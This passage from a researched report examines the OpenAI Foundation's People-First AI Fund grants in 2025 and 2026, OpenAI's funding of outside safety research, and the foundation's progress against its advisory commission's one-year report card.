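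One reply is that the foundation's wealth is mostly shares in a private company, which limits how quickly it can give money away, as Vox's *OpenAI accidentally built one of the world's richest charities. Now what?* (2026) points out. To raise cash, it would have to find buyers for the shares, receive dividends or get money from the company. Paying out $6.5 billion a year would mean selling about 5 percent of its shares every year. After ten years, it would have about 60 percent of them left, though these could be worth more than the original stake if the price kept rising.

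The timing also helps OpenAI's case. It promised the $50 million three months before the nonprofit's 26 percent stake in the company was settled, so nobody could have based the size of the fund on that stake. The interests the nonprofit held at the time might have paid nothing for years.

These replies explain why the foundation did not give away billions in December 2025, but they justify the $50 million figure less well. Giving ten times as much would have required selling only about 0.4 percent of its shares. When the directors announced the first grants, they had known the value of the stake for five weeks, yet they kept to the July budget. Their $25 billion commitment to health and AI resilience had no timetable, whereas a 5 percent annual payout would have distributed that sum in about four years.

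The foundation's giving sped up in 2026. It had approved $1 billion in grants over the previous eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the filing. So it could find large amounts of cash within about a year of receiving the shares. At that pace it would approve $1.5 billion a year, or 0.9 percent of its assets at the end of 2025, which is 30 times the size of the first fund but less than a fifth of what a private foundation of the same size would have to pay out.

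The Chronicle reported that members of the EyesOnOpenAI coalition planned to press the foundation to diversify instead of holding its shares, because a charity that owns little besides one AI company could lose most of its wealth in a crash. Taylor saw the foundation's tie to OpenAI as an advantage, since the stake grows as the company does. Both are right about how the stake affects the foundation's wealth, but they disagree about whether a charity should take that risk with money meant for the public.

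A bigger fund would have answered Howard's criticism, but some critics were more concerned about other problems. Catherine Bracy, who runs the nonprofit TechEquity, objected to OpenAI's influence over the money. She called the foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program" and said it would be one even if it spent $50 billion.

### Whose cash paid for the grants

The OpenAI Foundation reported the open-call grants on its own tax return, so it was the legal grant maker. But its savings could not have covered them. It began the year with about $14 million and needed at least $27 million more to pay that year's $41 million in grants by the end of December.

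Published accounts of the 2025 filing do not identify the source of the extra money. Ordinary donations are unlikely, because the nonprofit had raised $4,433 the year before. Interest on its savings had brought in less than $700,000. Almost everything else it owned was a claim on the company, so the company most likely gave it the cash or bought back some of its interests. The nonprofit could also have sold shares to an investor or borrowed the money.

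If the company gave the foundation the money, the grants did not reduce the foundation's stake, and the fund was in effect corporate giving through a charity. If the foundation sold shares, it was spending its own wealth. The nonprofit made the grants, probably with money from the company, but confirming that would take a statement from OpenAI or a full copy of the filing. The source of the $9.5 million in Board-directed grants, made in 2026, is also unknown.

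The nonprofit already depended on the company in smaller ways. In 2024 it paid its one employee $12,933, and related companies provided it with services and shared facilities. They also paid its directors. Taylor, for example, received $140,000 for a reported five hours a week. But OpenAI reported no gifts or grants to the nonprofit from related companies in 2024, so a gift of $27 million in 2025 would have been a new arrangement.

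The nonprofit paid for its 2024 grants with its own money. It took in $691,271 that year and spent $7.8 million, most of it on AI safety. Its net assets fell by about a third, to $14.0 million.

### What OpenAI paid outside safety researchers

In December 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment Fast Grants, a $10 million program for research on how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was a partner in it. The program shared its name with OpenAI's Superalignment team, which the company disbanded in May 2024.

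The nonprofit paid for a large part of this program. Its 2024 return lists 14 "Superalignment Research" grants to 13 institutions, totaling $4,927,000. Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, received $950,000 each, Stanford $524,000 and Harvard $518,000. The University of Michigan received two grants, including the smallest, $102,000. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that works on open AI models, received $250,000. The return does not account for the rest of the $10 million. The nonprofit reported no grants to individuals or foreign organizations that year, so if the program supported any, the money came from another source.

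The nonprofit made two other safety grants in 2024. It gave $1 million to the AI Safety Fund, which OpenAI and other leading AI developers had set up the year before to support independent research. It also gave $333,333 to the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco. In all, safety funding came to $6.26 million, or 82 percent of the nonprofit's grants. The remaining $1.35 million went to projects such as an AI tutor for school districts, advice for small farmers and research on economic opportunity.

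In 2024 the nonprofit funded university alignment labs directly. A year later, it ran an open call for the People-First AI Fund, but university labs could not apply. When it chose to fund community groups, the OpenAI Foundation already had experience with safety grants and a list of researchers it had funded.

The company itself made the next two awards for outside research. In late 2025 it offered up to $2 million for studies of AI and mental health. These studies count as safety research in the broad sense that Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer, because they concern harm to users, but they are not research on controlling advanced systems.

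Critics called the mental health program "grantwashing", according to The Chronicle. They feared that small grants would create conflicts of interest for researchers and prevent independent study of AI's harms, while the largest risks went unaddressed. The worry about conflicts is reasonable because people were already suing AI companies over chatbots' effects on users' mental health. OpenAI was paying for research that could help or hurt it in court, and a researcher hoping for a second grant might soften a damaging result. But $2 million seems unlikely to prevent independent study of the subject, which universities and public agencies can also fund.

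On February 19, 2026, the company announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research led by the UK's AI Security Institute. Its other backers included Microsoft, Anthropic and Amazon. Vox noted that the grant came from the company, not the foundation. The charge of grantwashing is weaker here because OpenAI was one of several funders and a government institute led the project. A researcher who criticized OpenAI would therefore have less reason to fear losing support.

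| Grant or program | Date | Amount | Paid or promised by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment research grants | Announced 2023, paid 2024 | $4.9 million | Nonprofit |
| AI Safety Fund | 2024 | $1 million | Nonprofit |
| Center for AI Safety | 2024 | $0.3 million | Nonprofit |
| Research on AI and mental health | Late 2025 | Up to $2 million | Company |
| The Alignment Project | February 2026 | $7.5 million | Company |

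These awards add up to about $15.8 million over roughly two years, less than a third of the first People-First AI Fund. The total leaves out any part of the Superalignment program that the nonprofit did not pay for, OpenAI's contracts with outside testers and, above all, the salaries and computing power of its own safety researchers. It is therefore a poor measure of how much OpenAI spends on safety overall. But outside researchers studying AI risks had less OpenAI money to compete for than small community charities did.

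### The nonprofit's safety committee

The nonprofit also has a safety role outside its grants. In May 2024 its board formed the Safety and Security Committee to oversee how OpenAI develops and releases its models. The committee spent 90 days on recommendations about independent oversight, security, transparency, work with outside groups and a single safety framework for the whole organization. OpenAI reported that the nonprofit and its related companies adopted them.

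This committee can halt the release of a model under the October 2025 settlement. Its chair is Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon. He was the only director of the nonprofit without a seat on the company's board at the time, so he led the safety reviews without also having a duty to the company's shareholders.

This power could matter more than any grant. A laboratory with $950,000 can show that a model deceives its users, but it cannot stop OpenAI from releasing the model, as the committee can. The committee does not replace outside research, however, because it oversees only OpenAI, depends heavily on what the company's staff find and report, and has no obligation to publish what it learns. Researchers at Berkeley or Princeton can study problems common to many companies' models and let everyone use the results.

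Bracy doubted that the nonprofit would ever use its authority against the company's interests, telling Vox, "They're never going to make a decision that is bad for the company". Kolter's position partly addresses that concern, but he is only one director.

OpenAI has also treated the company's own research as part of the nonprofit's charitable work. When it reported the nonprofit's 2024 accomplishments to the tax authorities, it listed a method for training models to reason about written safety rules and two papers on adversarial testing, alongside a free version of one of its models and an early preview of its video generator. The nonprofit did not pay for this work but took credit for it because it controls the company. In *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion to mitigate some of the jobs* (Beaty, 2026), Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, cautioned that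 tax forms are poorly suited to measuring how well OpenAI serves its mission. He said it is equally important to ask whether its products serve humanity.

### Was there a division of labor?

For a few months, OpenAI's nonprofit and company appeared to fund different kinds of work. Between December 2025 and February 2026, the nonprofit gave $40.5 million to community groups, while the company promised up to $9.5 million for research on mental health and alignment. If this division was settled policy, the absence of safety researchers from the People-First AI Fund would mean only that they had to ask the company for money instead.

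The tax filings do not support that explanation. In 2024 the nonprofit spent most of its grant money on safety research. In 2023 the partners it named included Duke University, a journalism institute at New York University, the American Journalism Project and the financial education charity Operation HOPE. OpenAI described that year's work as AI research and "impact projects". The nonprofit's priorities therefore changed between the two years.

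The company also supported communities itself. It ran the Nonprofit Jam, paid for local journalism and probably supplied much of the cash for the open-call grants. In March 2026 the foundation returned to safety research as part of its AI resilience program. The split between the company and the nonprofit lasted only a few months, and neither appears to have announced it as policy. A simpler reading of the filings is that the nonprofit paid for whichever grant program OpenAI was running at the time, which was Superalignment in 2024 and the People-First AI Fund in 2025.

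## The second fund and the commission's one-year test, 2026

The OpenAI Foundation took applications for a second People-First AI Fund from June 15 to July 15, 2026, and announced the recipients on October 1. It awarded $50 million to 163 charities based in 35 states and Washington, D.C. The average grant was about $307,000, more than 50% larger than the average open-call grant in 2025. The Commission had wanted the public to judge the nonprofit's progress after one year, and by the time of the October announcement, more than a year had passed since its report.

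### New subjects and new rules

| | 2025 open call | 2026 fund |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | AI literacy, community innovation, economic opportunity | Community support services, arts and culture, local journalism and media |
| Annual budget of applicants | Below $10 million, preferably above $500,000 | $500,000 to $10 million, preferably $1 million to $8 million |
| Regranting | Not allowed | Allowed for selected organizations |
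| Total awarded | $40.5 million | $50 million |
| Recipients | 208 | 163 |
| Average grant | about $195,000 | about $307,000 |

Under community support services, the OpenAI Foundation gave priority to charities that help people with legal problems, public benefits or disabilities. It wanted arts groups to explore how AI could bring in more people without displacing human creativity, and newsrooms to explore how AI could make reliable local information easier to get. These subjects were closer to the 2025 recipients' existing work than to what the 2025 call had asked for. At least 17 arts groups and 13 media organizations had won grants in the first round, although neither field was a funding area then. The arts and media were also among the Commission's ten priorities.

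The change moved the fund's emphasis from public understanding of AI to charities' own use of it. Some grants still supported AI literacy, including those for groups that teach people to find their way through the news "in a world with AI". The foundation also still favored applicants that design their projects with residents. But a charity that mainly taught retirees about AI, which clearly fit a category in 2025, would have had no obvious category in 2026. The foundation dropped economic opportunity from the list shortly after announcing a separate program on jobs.

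The $500,000 minimum budget, a preference in 2025, became a requirement, so a charity with $400,000 could no longer apply. It could still get money indirectly if a community foundation or another regranting organization in its area won a grant. Regranting organizations had to spend less than $15 million a year on their own operations, not counting the money they passed on. They could use their grants only for the fund's three subjects and could not give money to individuals.

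The Grant Brief (2026), a newsletter for charities seeking grants, reported that a grant could not exceed 10 percent of the recipient's annual budget, the limit Vota had described in 2025. The grants website Granted AI reported the same limit and added that the grants were one-time awards. Leaving aside regranting organizations, which had separate terms, an average grant of $307,000 would mean an average budget of at least $3 million, compared with at least $1.9 million for the 2025 average grant. So the foundation either chose larger charities in 2026 or gave them amounts closer to the maximum.

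As in 2025, programs and centers inside larger institutions could not apply. This time the foundation named academic research centers, university-affiliated institutes and think tanks as examples. University alignment labs had already been ineligible. It is unclear whether the rule excluded a think tank that is an independent charity, because it concerns units "housed within larger institutions". Even if eligible, such a think tank would have struggled to present AI policy research as legal aid, art or journalism. OpenAI's company was a more likely source of money for that work than its foundation. In August 2026, according to Semafor, the company gave 14 projects on economic opportunity and societal resilience $1 million in total, plus up to $1 million in credits for using its models.

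### The 163 recipients

Most of the recipients were new to the fund, though a few had also received money in 2025. The OpenAI Foundation reported in its October announcement that many recipients hoped to use AI for administration so that staff could spend more time with the people they serve. The August Wilson African American Cultural Center in Pittsburgh, for instance, planned to spend less time on office work and more on artists and community programs.

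Several of the projects it described are more ambitious:

- JustFix, in New York, is exploring tools that help renters understand rent records and deal with an eviction. Renters, organizers and legal aid groups are shaping the work. The Commission had suggested something very similar.
- Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, in California, is testing AI for taking on new clients and for producing material in several languages.
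- The Nashville Jazz Workshop plans to make its concert archive searchable and may build a listening companion for people new to jazz.
- Honolulu Civil Beat, a newsroom in Hawaii, uses AI to make public records about the state legislature easier to search.

Of the recipients in the published examples, only the Rural Opportunity Institute in North Carolina has figures for its results. It helps rural schools claim public money for students' mental health care. Before the grant, with AI supporting its back office, it helped partner schools double their Medicaid revenue and triple the number of students they served. The foundation did not say how much of the improvement came from AI.

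Some of the journalism money will reach other newsrooms. The American Journalism Project, which the nonprofit named as a partner in 2023, invests in local news organizations around the country. The Colorado News Collaborative connects 200 local news organizations in Colorado and is setting up a network where they can learn about AI together.

None of the three subjects covers safety research, though a legal aid group that tested whether tenant-screening software made unfair decisions might have qualified, as it might have in 2025.

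### The foundation's other programs

By this time the fund was a small part of the foundation's giving. In March the OpenAI Foundation introduced its first large programs and promised at least $1 billion over the following year for life sciences, AI resilience, jobs and economic impact, and programs still to come (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). The second People-First AI Fund was 5 percent of that sum. In April the foundation announced its first $100 million for life sciences, with Alzheimer's disease as the main target, and in September it added more than $125 million for public scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026, *Public Data for Health*). The jobs program began in late May. In August the foundation started a civil society program with a $100 million commitment to the Common Health Coalition, a national health collaborative.

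It is less clear whether the AI resilience program had paid for any safety research by December 2026. Wojciech Zaremba, who leads it, wrote that the foundation was "working to finalize" more than $130 million in grants and would name the recipients soon. Blockchain.News' *OpenAI Foundation Launches $130M AI resilience push* (2026) dates the announcement to June 1. The program covers biological threats, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people, and the safety of AI models. On model safety, Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* called for independent institutions to evaluate models, public infrastructure to check that companies deploy them safely, and further work on alignment.

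The ten latest posts on the OpenAI Foundation's website in late November did not include a list of recipients. The foundation had probably paid out some of the money by then, because it wrote in August that it was supporting better detection of biological threats. It does not appear to have named any grants for model safety. Zaremba did not say how the foundation would divide the $130 million among the four areas. An equal split would give model safety about $32 million, twice as much as all the outside safety awards that OpenAI's nonprofit and company made between 2024 and early 2026.

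### The Commission's test

At the end of its report, the Commission to Advise OpenAI's Nonprofit wrote: "A year from now, the world will look back. So will we." It wanted an independent author to publish a report card on OpenAI and its peers, and it suggested five criteria but no threshold for passing. It asked for "fidelity to principle over volume of activity", so a long list of grants would not be enough for a good mark.

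#### A mission and values charter

The Commission's opening criterion was whether the nonprofit had adopted the binding mission and values charter from Recommendation 1 and was following it.

The OpenAI Foundation does not appear to have adopted one. It displays its mission at the top of its website, but the mission is years older than the Commission's report and would fit almost any charitable use of AI. The foundation has described some of its grants as reflecting "people-first values" without explaining what these values require of it.

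The October 2025 settlement with the attorneys general is the best evidence on the other side. It legally binds the company's directors to put the mission first on safety and security. This does part of what the Commission wanted from a charter, with more legal force than a statement of values would have. But the settlement contains no principles for choosing grants or staff, so a community group that thought the foundation was neglecting ordinary people could not point to a clause the foundation had broken.

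#### Money for civic infrastructure

The next criterion was whether capital had gone to "civic infrastructure, field capacity, and systems that return agency to people". The foundation's case is strongest here. Across the two rounds it gave $100 million to 377 recipients, counting a charity twice if it received money in both. Recipients include legal aid offices, libraries, immigrant centers, local newsrooms and organizing networks such as PICO California. The grants to the American Journalism Project and the Colorado News Collaborative build up a whole field, not just one organization.

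The $100 million for the Common Health Coalition could also count. According to Makanju in *AI for Civil Society and Philanthropy*, the coalition will work with state health departments, clinics and community organizations. Its first goal is to double hepatitis C cure rates in Alabama, Illinois, Louisiana and Massachusetts. A cure has existed for more than a decade, but two-thirds of Americans with the disease remain untreated. AI tools would help staff find patients who have dropped out of care. The Commission's report mentions a hepatitis C project that OpenAI employees were already working on, so the idea did not start with the communities the members visited.

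Part of the case against is that the People-First grants are small. They total $100 million, which is about 0.06 percent of the $167 billion in the foundation's latest tax filing and less than half of what the foundation announced for life sciences between April and September 2026.

The Commission put community organizing and workers' power near the top of its list, and it wanted cooperatives and resident-run data trusts. The foundation has funded some organizing groups, but it named neither organizing nor labor among the 2026 subjects. A legal aid office that uses AI to answer more calls gives people better service, and more agency if they keep their homes as a result, but it doesn't give them a say over how landlords or employers use AI. The foundation met the criterion in part, if the criterion is read generously.

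#### Community governance

The Commission also wanted to know "whether community governance existed as a structure with consequence". It had recommended advisory bodies, formal ways to object, and a record of how public input changed the nonprofit's decisions.

The strongest evidence for progress is the new rule on regranting. A community foundation that wins a grant chooses which local groups get the money, so OpenAI no longer makes all the funding decisions. The OpenAI Foundation also reported that it had revised the 2026 subjects and eligibility rules after community feedback. In August, Makanju promised that "shared decision-making with trusted organizations" would guide the civil society program.

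None of this amounts to a governing structure. The regranting organizations work within subjects the foundation chose. The foundation did not publish the feedback or say which suggestions it had rejected, and Makanju did not explain who would share in which decisions. The foundation has not announced a community council with a vote, a veto or even a published membership.

In 2026 OpenAI's boards gained David Vélez, founder of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, chief executive of the bank BNY. In September the OpenAI Foundation added Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who had worked at the U.S. government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He founded the Alignment Research Center, one of the few safety groups in the Commission's consultation. Christiano joined the committee that can halt a model's release, and he will attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting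 observer. His appointment strengthens independent oversight of safety, which the Commission also wanted, but it does not give the people affected by the foundation's grants any more control over those grants.

#### Changes in grantmaking

The report card's fourth criterion is whether philanthropic routines have changed to "share influence, seed innovation, and dignify human leadership". Several of the fund's practices fit this description. Most of its grants are unrestricted, charities new to AI can apply, and the foundation does not require them to use OpenAI's products. The foundation repeated the open call within a year and corrected one of the first round's weaknesses by admitting regranting organizations. Many charities would consider this better treatment than they get from older foundations.

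Other changes the Commission asked for are missing. It wanted multi-year commitments, but the 2026 grants are one-time awards. A youth center that hires a counselor with such a grant will have to find the salary elsewhere when the money runs out. The foundation has not announced term limits for the staff who choose grants, periods of work in community organizations, or incentives for charities to cooperate. It also does not seem to have formally committed to human leadership.

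It may be too early to judge some of this. The OpenAI Foundation announced its first hires only in March 2026, and term limits have little effect on new staff. In August it described its team as "still small" and advertised more than 20 positions, including a head of grant operations. It could have used these openings to follow the Commission's advice and recruit from the communities that technological change harms most. It instead asked for scientists, grantmakers and operators who could work with the urgency of a startup, though it also welcomed people from "non-traditional backgrounds".

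#### The conduct of other AI companies

The Commission's last criterion was whether OpenAI's peers had shown "similar integrity", particularly in how they responded to AI's effects on people, such as job loss.

The available evidence is thin and mostly about research. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026) describes fellowships at Google and its DeepMind unit that include some safety work, and academic grants and residencies at Microsoft and Meta. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offered up to $50,000 per project for safety research on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The grants came as credits for Tinker, the company's own service, so they also bring researchers to its product.

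These programs show that other companies support outside research, which counts in their favor. They provide little evidence about what the companies owe to workers who lose their jobs to AI, the one example the Commission gave. It is also hard to judge these companies by the same criteria as OpenAI, because the Commission considered OpenAI's nonprofit unique in its accountability to two attorneys general. A company without such a nonprofit could treat displaced workers well and still have no record on most of the other criteria.

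### Dashboards and annual reports

The Commission had also asked the nonprofit to publish its selection criteria, a dashboard of its grants and their results, and a yearly report that would include its mistakes.

The foundation did best on selection criteria. For the 2026 fund, it published the subjects it would fund, the qualities it looked for and its budget limits, along with its preference for budgets between $1 million and $8 million. Applicants could use these criteria to tell whether they were likely to be considered, but the criteria were too general to explain why one of two similar theaters won.

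It has not published anything like the dashboard. It names each round's recipients and their locations, which covers the dashboard's geographic part, but it did not disclose individual amounts in the first round and has not reported results for either round. The amounts should become easier to find once the full 2025 tax return circulates, since the 2024 return listed every grant separately. A tax return would still be a poor substitute for a dashboard, because the 2025 figures became public eleven months after the year ended and the form does not require a report of what each grant accomplished.

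The foundation does not seem to have issued an annual report either. Its October 2026 announcement mentions "lessons from the 2025 Fund" and community feedback, and readers can infer some of the lessons from the changed rules. For example, the decision to admit regranting organizations suggests that the first round missed grassroots groups. The foundation did not describe its mistakes, which was the harder part of the request. It had also still not published its list of AI resilience grants almost six months after Zaremba wrote that the list would come soon.

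### The report card

Probably no one has published an independent report card of the kind the Commission proposed. The foundation's recent posts in late November 2026 did not include one, and Slashdot and IT之家 did not mention one in their accounts of its tax filing the following week. A small organization could still have published an assessment that attracted little notice.

The idea could easily lapse because the Commission had not named an author, asked OpenAI to pay for the work or stayed in existence to do it. Many of the organizations that know the subject best also have a stake in the result. Members of EyesOnOpenAI have campaigned against the company, hundreds of other charities have received its money, and thousands more have applied for it.

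The nearest equivalent is probably the AI Safety Index, in which the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, grades leading AI companies on how they manage the risks of their models. The index is independent and compares OpenAI with its peers, as the Commission wished. But it was first published in 2024, before the Commission existed, and it does not cover whether a charity shares power with the communities it funds.

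## Why the first money went to civic and local causes

OpenAI has explained why it created the People-First AI Fund but does not appear to have explained why the fund left out safety research. Its documents, grants and tax filings show what it did and when, but any account of its motives is partly inference.

### OpenAI's stated reason

When OpenAI announced the fund in July 2025, it wrote that it was answering the Commission's call for "immediate and direct support" to frontline organizations, which often have few resources. The OpenAI Foundation also wrote in June 2026 that it had launched the fund "at the recommendation of our Nonprofit Commission".

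When OpenAI announced the grantees in December 2025, it said the fund supported work in the areas that communities had identified as most important. Many recipients had never used AI, which OpenAI presented as a sign that the fund was reaching the trusted local groups it was meant for.

These statements explain why OpenAI might give a grant to a community center, but not why safety laboratories were ineligible. OpenAI did not mention safety research in either announcement, even to say that another program would fund it. It could have said so by December, because the foundation had already committed part of its $25 billion pledge to AI resilience.

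The foundation came closer to an explanation in August 2026. After describing its long-term investments, Makanju wrote that it was "equally important" to ask how AI can help people with the challenges they face today. This is an argument for funding both kinds of work, but it appeared eight months after the first grants, in an announcement of a different program, so it may not have been the directors' reasoning in 2025.

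The stated reason is accurate but incomplete. The Commission also asked for safety research, and OpenAI has not said why it acted on the request for an emergency fund first.

### The Commission's members and mandate

As soon as OpenAI named the Commission, some critics noticed that its members knew California's charities well but had no clear experience with AI governance. On this view, OpenAI asked people from labor organizing, health and education what communities needed, so they recommended money for community groups. If their backgrounds decided the outcome, the fund should closely resemble their report.

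The fund resembles the report in its support for trusted local groups and AI literacy. The members also made safety research easy to overlook by leaving it out of their ten recommendations. But OpenAI dropped community organizing from the list of funding areas, and left out the climate work and scientific innovation that the members had suggested for the emergency fund. If it could remove subjects they wanted, it could also have added safety research, which they had requested elsewhere in the report.

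OpenAI's instructions to the Commission probably mattered more than its choice of members. When it announced the Commission in April 2025, OpenAI already described a philanthropy "whose capacity to invest in communities" would grow with the value of the company. On May 15, two months before the Commission reported, OpenAI's lawyers wrote to Bonta that it would help the nonprofit use AI "to broadly benefit the citizens of California and beyond".

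The Commission helps explain which community projects OpenAI funded, but OpenAI had chosen community benefit as the subject before the members gave their advice. A panel that included an alignment researcher would probably have put safety research among its main recommendations. Because the advice was nonbinding, it is impossible to know whether the board would have funded that research.

### Two readings of "benefits all of humanity"

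OpenAI's directors may have thought that grants should serve the nonprofit's mission mainly by spreading AI's benefits, and that preventing disasters was the company's job.

In its September call for applications, OpenAI described "ensuring broad deployment of benefits" as core to its identity. In their letter to Bonta, the lawyers treated safety and charity as separate tasks. They wrote that the nonprofit would make sure OpenAI led the industry in safety, citing the company's own alignment research and adversarial testing. The nonprofit's new wealth would instead support "democratized AI" in areas like health, education, public services and scientific discovery. A director who accepted this division would see no need for a safety grant.

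Critics of the restructuring put more weight on safety. Not for Private Gain (2025) argues that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, but that its mission is for AGI to benefit humanity, not merely to build it. The coalition's petition, published by the San Francisco Foundation, describes OpenAI's assets as dedicated to "safe, beneficial" AGI. The petition also quotes an earlier OpenAI statement about three dangers: machines pursuing goals wrongly specified by their operators, malicious people subverting AI systems, and "an out-of-control economy that grows without resulting in improvements to human lives".

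The People-First grants have some connection to the economic danger, since they support job training and groups that might help people share in AI's gains. They do little about the other two dangers. OpenAI's earlier statement suggests that it once saw addressing all three as part of its mission.

It is documented that OpenAI described the fund in terms of shared benefits, but much less certain that the directors left out safety research because of a settled view of the mission. Under the same mission, the nonprofit spent 82 percent of its 2024 grants on safety, which it would not have done if the directors had consistently thought its money should go to spreading benefits. That view would also have made it hard to justify a fund limited to the United States, because most of humanity lives elsewhere.

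### Goodwill while the restructuring was under review

OpenAI had reason to want charities on its side in 2025 because it needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring, and many of its most organized opponents were Californian charities. When OpenAI named the Commission's members, Fortune (2025) wrote that the timing and the panel's high profile suggested the Commission might be "only partly about philanthropy".

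The pressure continued while OpenAI planned and ran the fund. According to Nonprofit Quarterly, the EyesOnOpenAI coalition met Bonta in May and sent him an urgent letter in June. On August 4, more than 100 people and groups, including the AI scientist Geoffrey Hinton, signed an open letter demanding more transparency about the restructuring. Encode (2025) reported that the coalition organized the letter with the main writers of Not For Private Gain and The Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog. The San Francisco Examiner's *Why advocates say OpenAI's $100B nonprofit plan is a bad deal* (2025) reported that advocates and leading philanthropies urged both attorneys general to reject the plan in late September, midway through the fund's application period.

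The two attorneys general announced their agreements in October, after applications had closed and while nearly 3,000 charities were waiting to hear from OpenAI. A waiting charity has a reason to avoid criticizing a possible donor. However, no applicant is known to have kept quiet for this reason, and most small charities probably had no plans to comment on OpenAI's legal structure.

OpenAI clearly wanted better relations with charities and used those relations in its defense. Its lawyers cited the Commission in the May letter and also told Bonta about partnerships with California nonprofits, including Mobile Pathways, which helps immigration advocates, and Common Sense Media, which works on children's use of technology. Around the same time, OpenAI's representatives emailed individual coalition members to propose a partnership built on "trust, transparency, and shared goals".

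None of this proves that OpenAI created the fund to influence the attorneys general. No known public document shows anyone at OpenAI giving that as a purpose. The large share of grants that went to California fits that theory but has other possible explanations.

A desire for goodwill could explain why OpenAI preferred community groups to safety researchers. A fund for small charities could reach thousands of applicants, many of them in the same civic networks as the coalition, while a safety program would have reached a few dozen laboratories. But safety advocates were also lobbying the attorneys general, and they had worked with the coalition on the August letter. A company trying to reduce opposition from all its critics could have added a few safety grants at little cost.

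### Coalition members among the grantees

If OpenAI had used the fund to win over its critics, coalition members might appear unusually often among the recipients. The coalition's January 2025 letter, which the San Francisco Foundation published with its signatories, and its April petition together name a little over 60 organizations. Two of them match names on the list of 208 grantees:

- **PICO California**, whose executive director, Joseph Tomás McKellar, signed both documents.
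- **Creser Capital Fund**, which appears to be the charitable arm of Creser Capital. Creser's chief executive and co-founder, Juan Hernandez III, signed the petition.

Some other names are similar but belong to different organizations. The Ella Baker Institute in New York received a grant, while the Ella Baker Center for Human Rights signed the petition. The comparison would also miss any group that joined the coalition later without signing either document.

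Two grants could suggest favoritism, an ordinary result or even a poor one, depending on how many coalition members applied, which OpenAI has not published. Many members could not have applied because the Teamsters and other unions had the wrong tax status, Omidyar Network signed as a limited liability company, and large foundations exceeded the budget limit.

The overlap between coalition members and grant winners proves very little by itself. About 7 percent of all applicants won grants. If 29 coalition members applied and did as well as everyone else, two would have won. If ten applied, two winners would mean a success rate of 20 percent, nearly three times the average, but a random draw would still give ten applicants two or more grants about 15 percent of the time. If only PICO and Creser applied, the chance of both winning in a random draw would be about 1 in 200, but they might have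 won because they were strong applicants.

PICO's experience is more informative. Its $450,000 grant was more than twice the open-call average, but OpenAI attached no conditions that would have helped it buy PICO's silence, if that was its aim. PICO stayed in the coalition, and McKellar wrote to The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the grants "should only be the beginning".

The coalition also stayed active. In May 2026, the Economic Security Project announced that the coalition had asked Bonta to revisit his agreement with OpenAI because of evidence from Musk's lawsuit. The coalition wanted an independent valuation of the nonprofit's assets before the company sold shares to the public. In July, Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI’s corporate switch from nonprofit status*, called on the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of stock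 markets, to get involved.

The coalition continued its campaign after the grants, but OpenAI may still have hoped they would improve its reputation, especially among the many charities that had never taken a position on the restructuring.

### The subpoenas

While OpenAI was courting charities, it subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The nonprofits, which included the San Francisco Foundation and other coalition members, considered the demands overly broad and a form of legal intimidation. The Chronicle reported that OpenAI wanted internal communications about the groups' organizing and funding, and was looking for ties to Musk. Tyler Johnston, the founder of The Midas Project, said OpenAI had also demanded his group's communications with journalists.

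Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, disputed the charge of intimidation. According to The Decoder, he said the subpoenas were meant to preserve evidence in the lawsuit with Musk and to find possible conflicts of interest or links to competitors. He pointed out that Encode, one of the subpoenaed groups, had sided with Musk early in the case.

Kwon's explanation is more convincing for Encode than for the San Francisco Foundation. Judith Bell, the foundation's chief impact officer, told NBC News that the foundation criticized OpenAI because of the foundation's own focus on philanthropy. She was concerned because OpenAI had built up its assets for a charitable purpose. A community foundation would have reason to care about this whether or not Musk was suing.

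The subpoenas are hard to reconcile with a simple plan to win over Californian charities, since they antagonized a large community foundation with close ties to many of them. OpenAI may have meant to reward small charities while pressuring the groups that led the opposition. The San Francisco Foundation, Encode and The Midas Project did not receive People-First grants. But PICO, which had been in the coalition since January, did receive one, and the fund's rules were a poor fit for the San Francisco Foundation anyway.

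Alternatively, different people may have been pursuing different aims. Daniel Zingale and the outside reviewers were reading applications while the company's lawyers were fighting Musk. Robert Ross, who had served on the Commission, told The Chronicle that inside the company "you can see there's this epic struggle between mission and profit". He said OpenAI had convened the Commission when it had to work out how to run a philanthropy of unprecedented size while its business grew rapidly. He saw the subpoenas as a sign of the AI industry's "hyper competitive culture".

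Ross's account makes it easier to understand how OpenAI could give one critic an unrestricted grant and subpoena another. It is also one of the few from someone who had spent time with the company's senior people. But he was speaking about OpenAI in general, and did not say why safety research was missing or that the struggle had affected who received grants.

### Publicity

When Catherine Bracy called the foundation a corporate social responsibility program, she was comparing it to something that companies run partly to look good.

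In the discussion that Larks started on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to find the most effective ways to do good, Erich Grunewald called the recipients the "most PR-optimized list of donations" he had ever seen. He added that many of the charities did some good and had the best of intentions. DavidNash thought it made more sense to count the money as part of OpenAI's marketing budget. NickLaing agreed but found this sad and "a bit manipulative".

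OpenAI made many small grants to sympathetic groups across the country, as a company seeking publicity probably would. A grant to a youth orchestra or a veterans' charity makes a pleasant story for a local newspaper. Funding safety research is riskier for OpenAI, because a laboratory might discover something embarrassing about its models.

But a fund sincerely meant to help communities would produce much the same list, and the commenters offered no other evidence of OpenAI's motives. Some of OpenAI's choices were also poor marketing. It described only 18 of the 208 recipients, did not publish the size of their grants, and did not require them to use ChatGPT. It also gave money to a member of the coalition that was campaigning against it.

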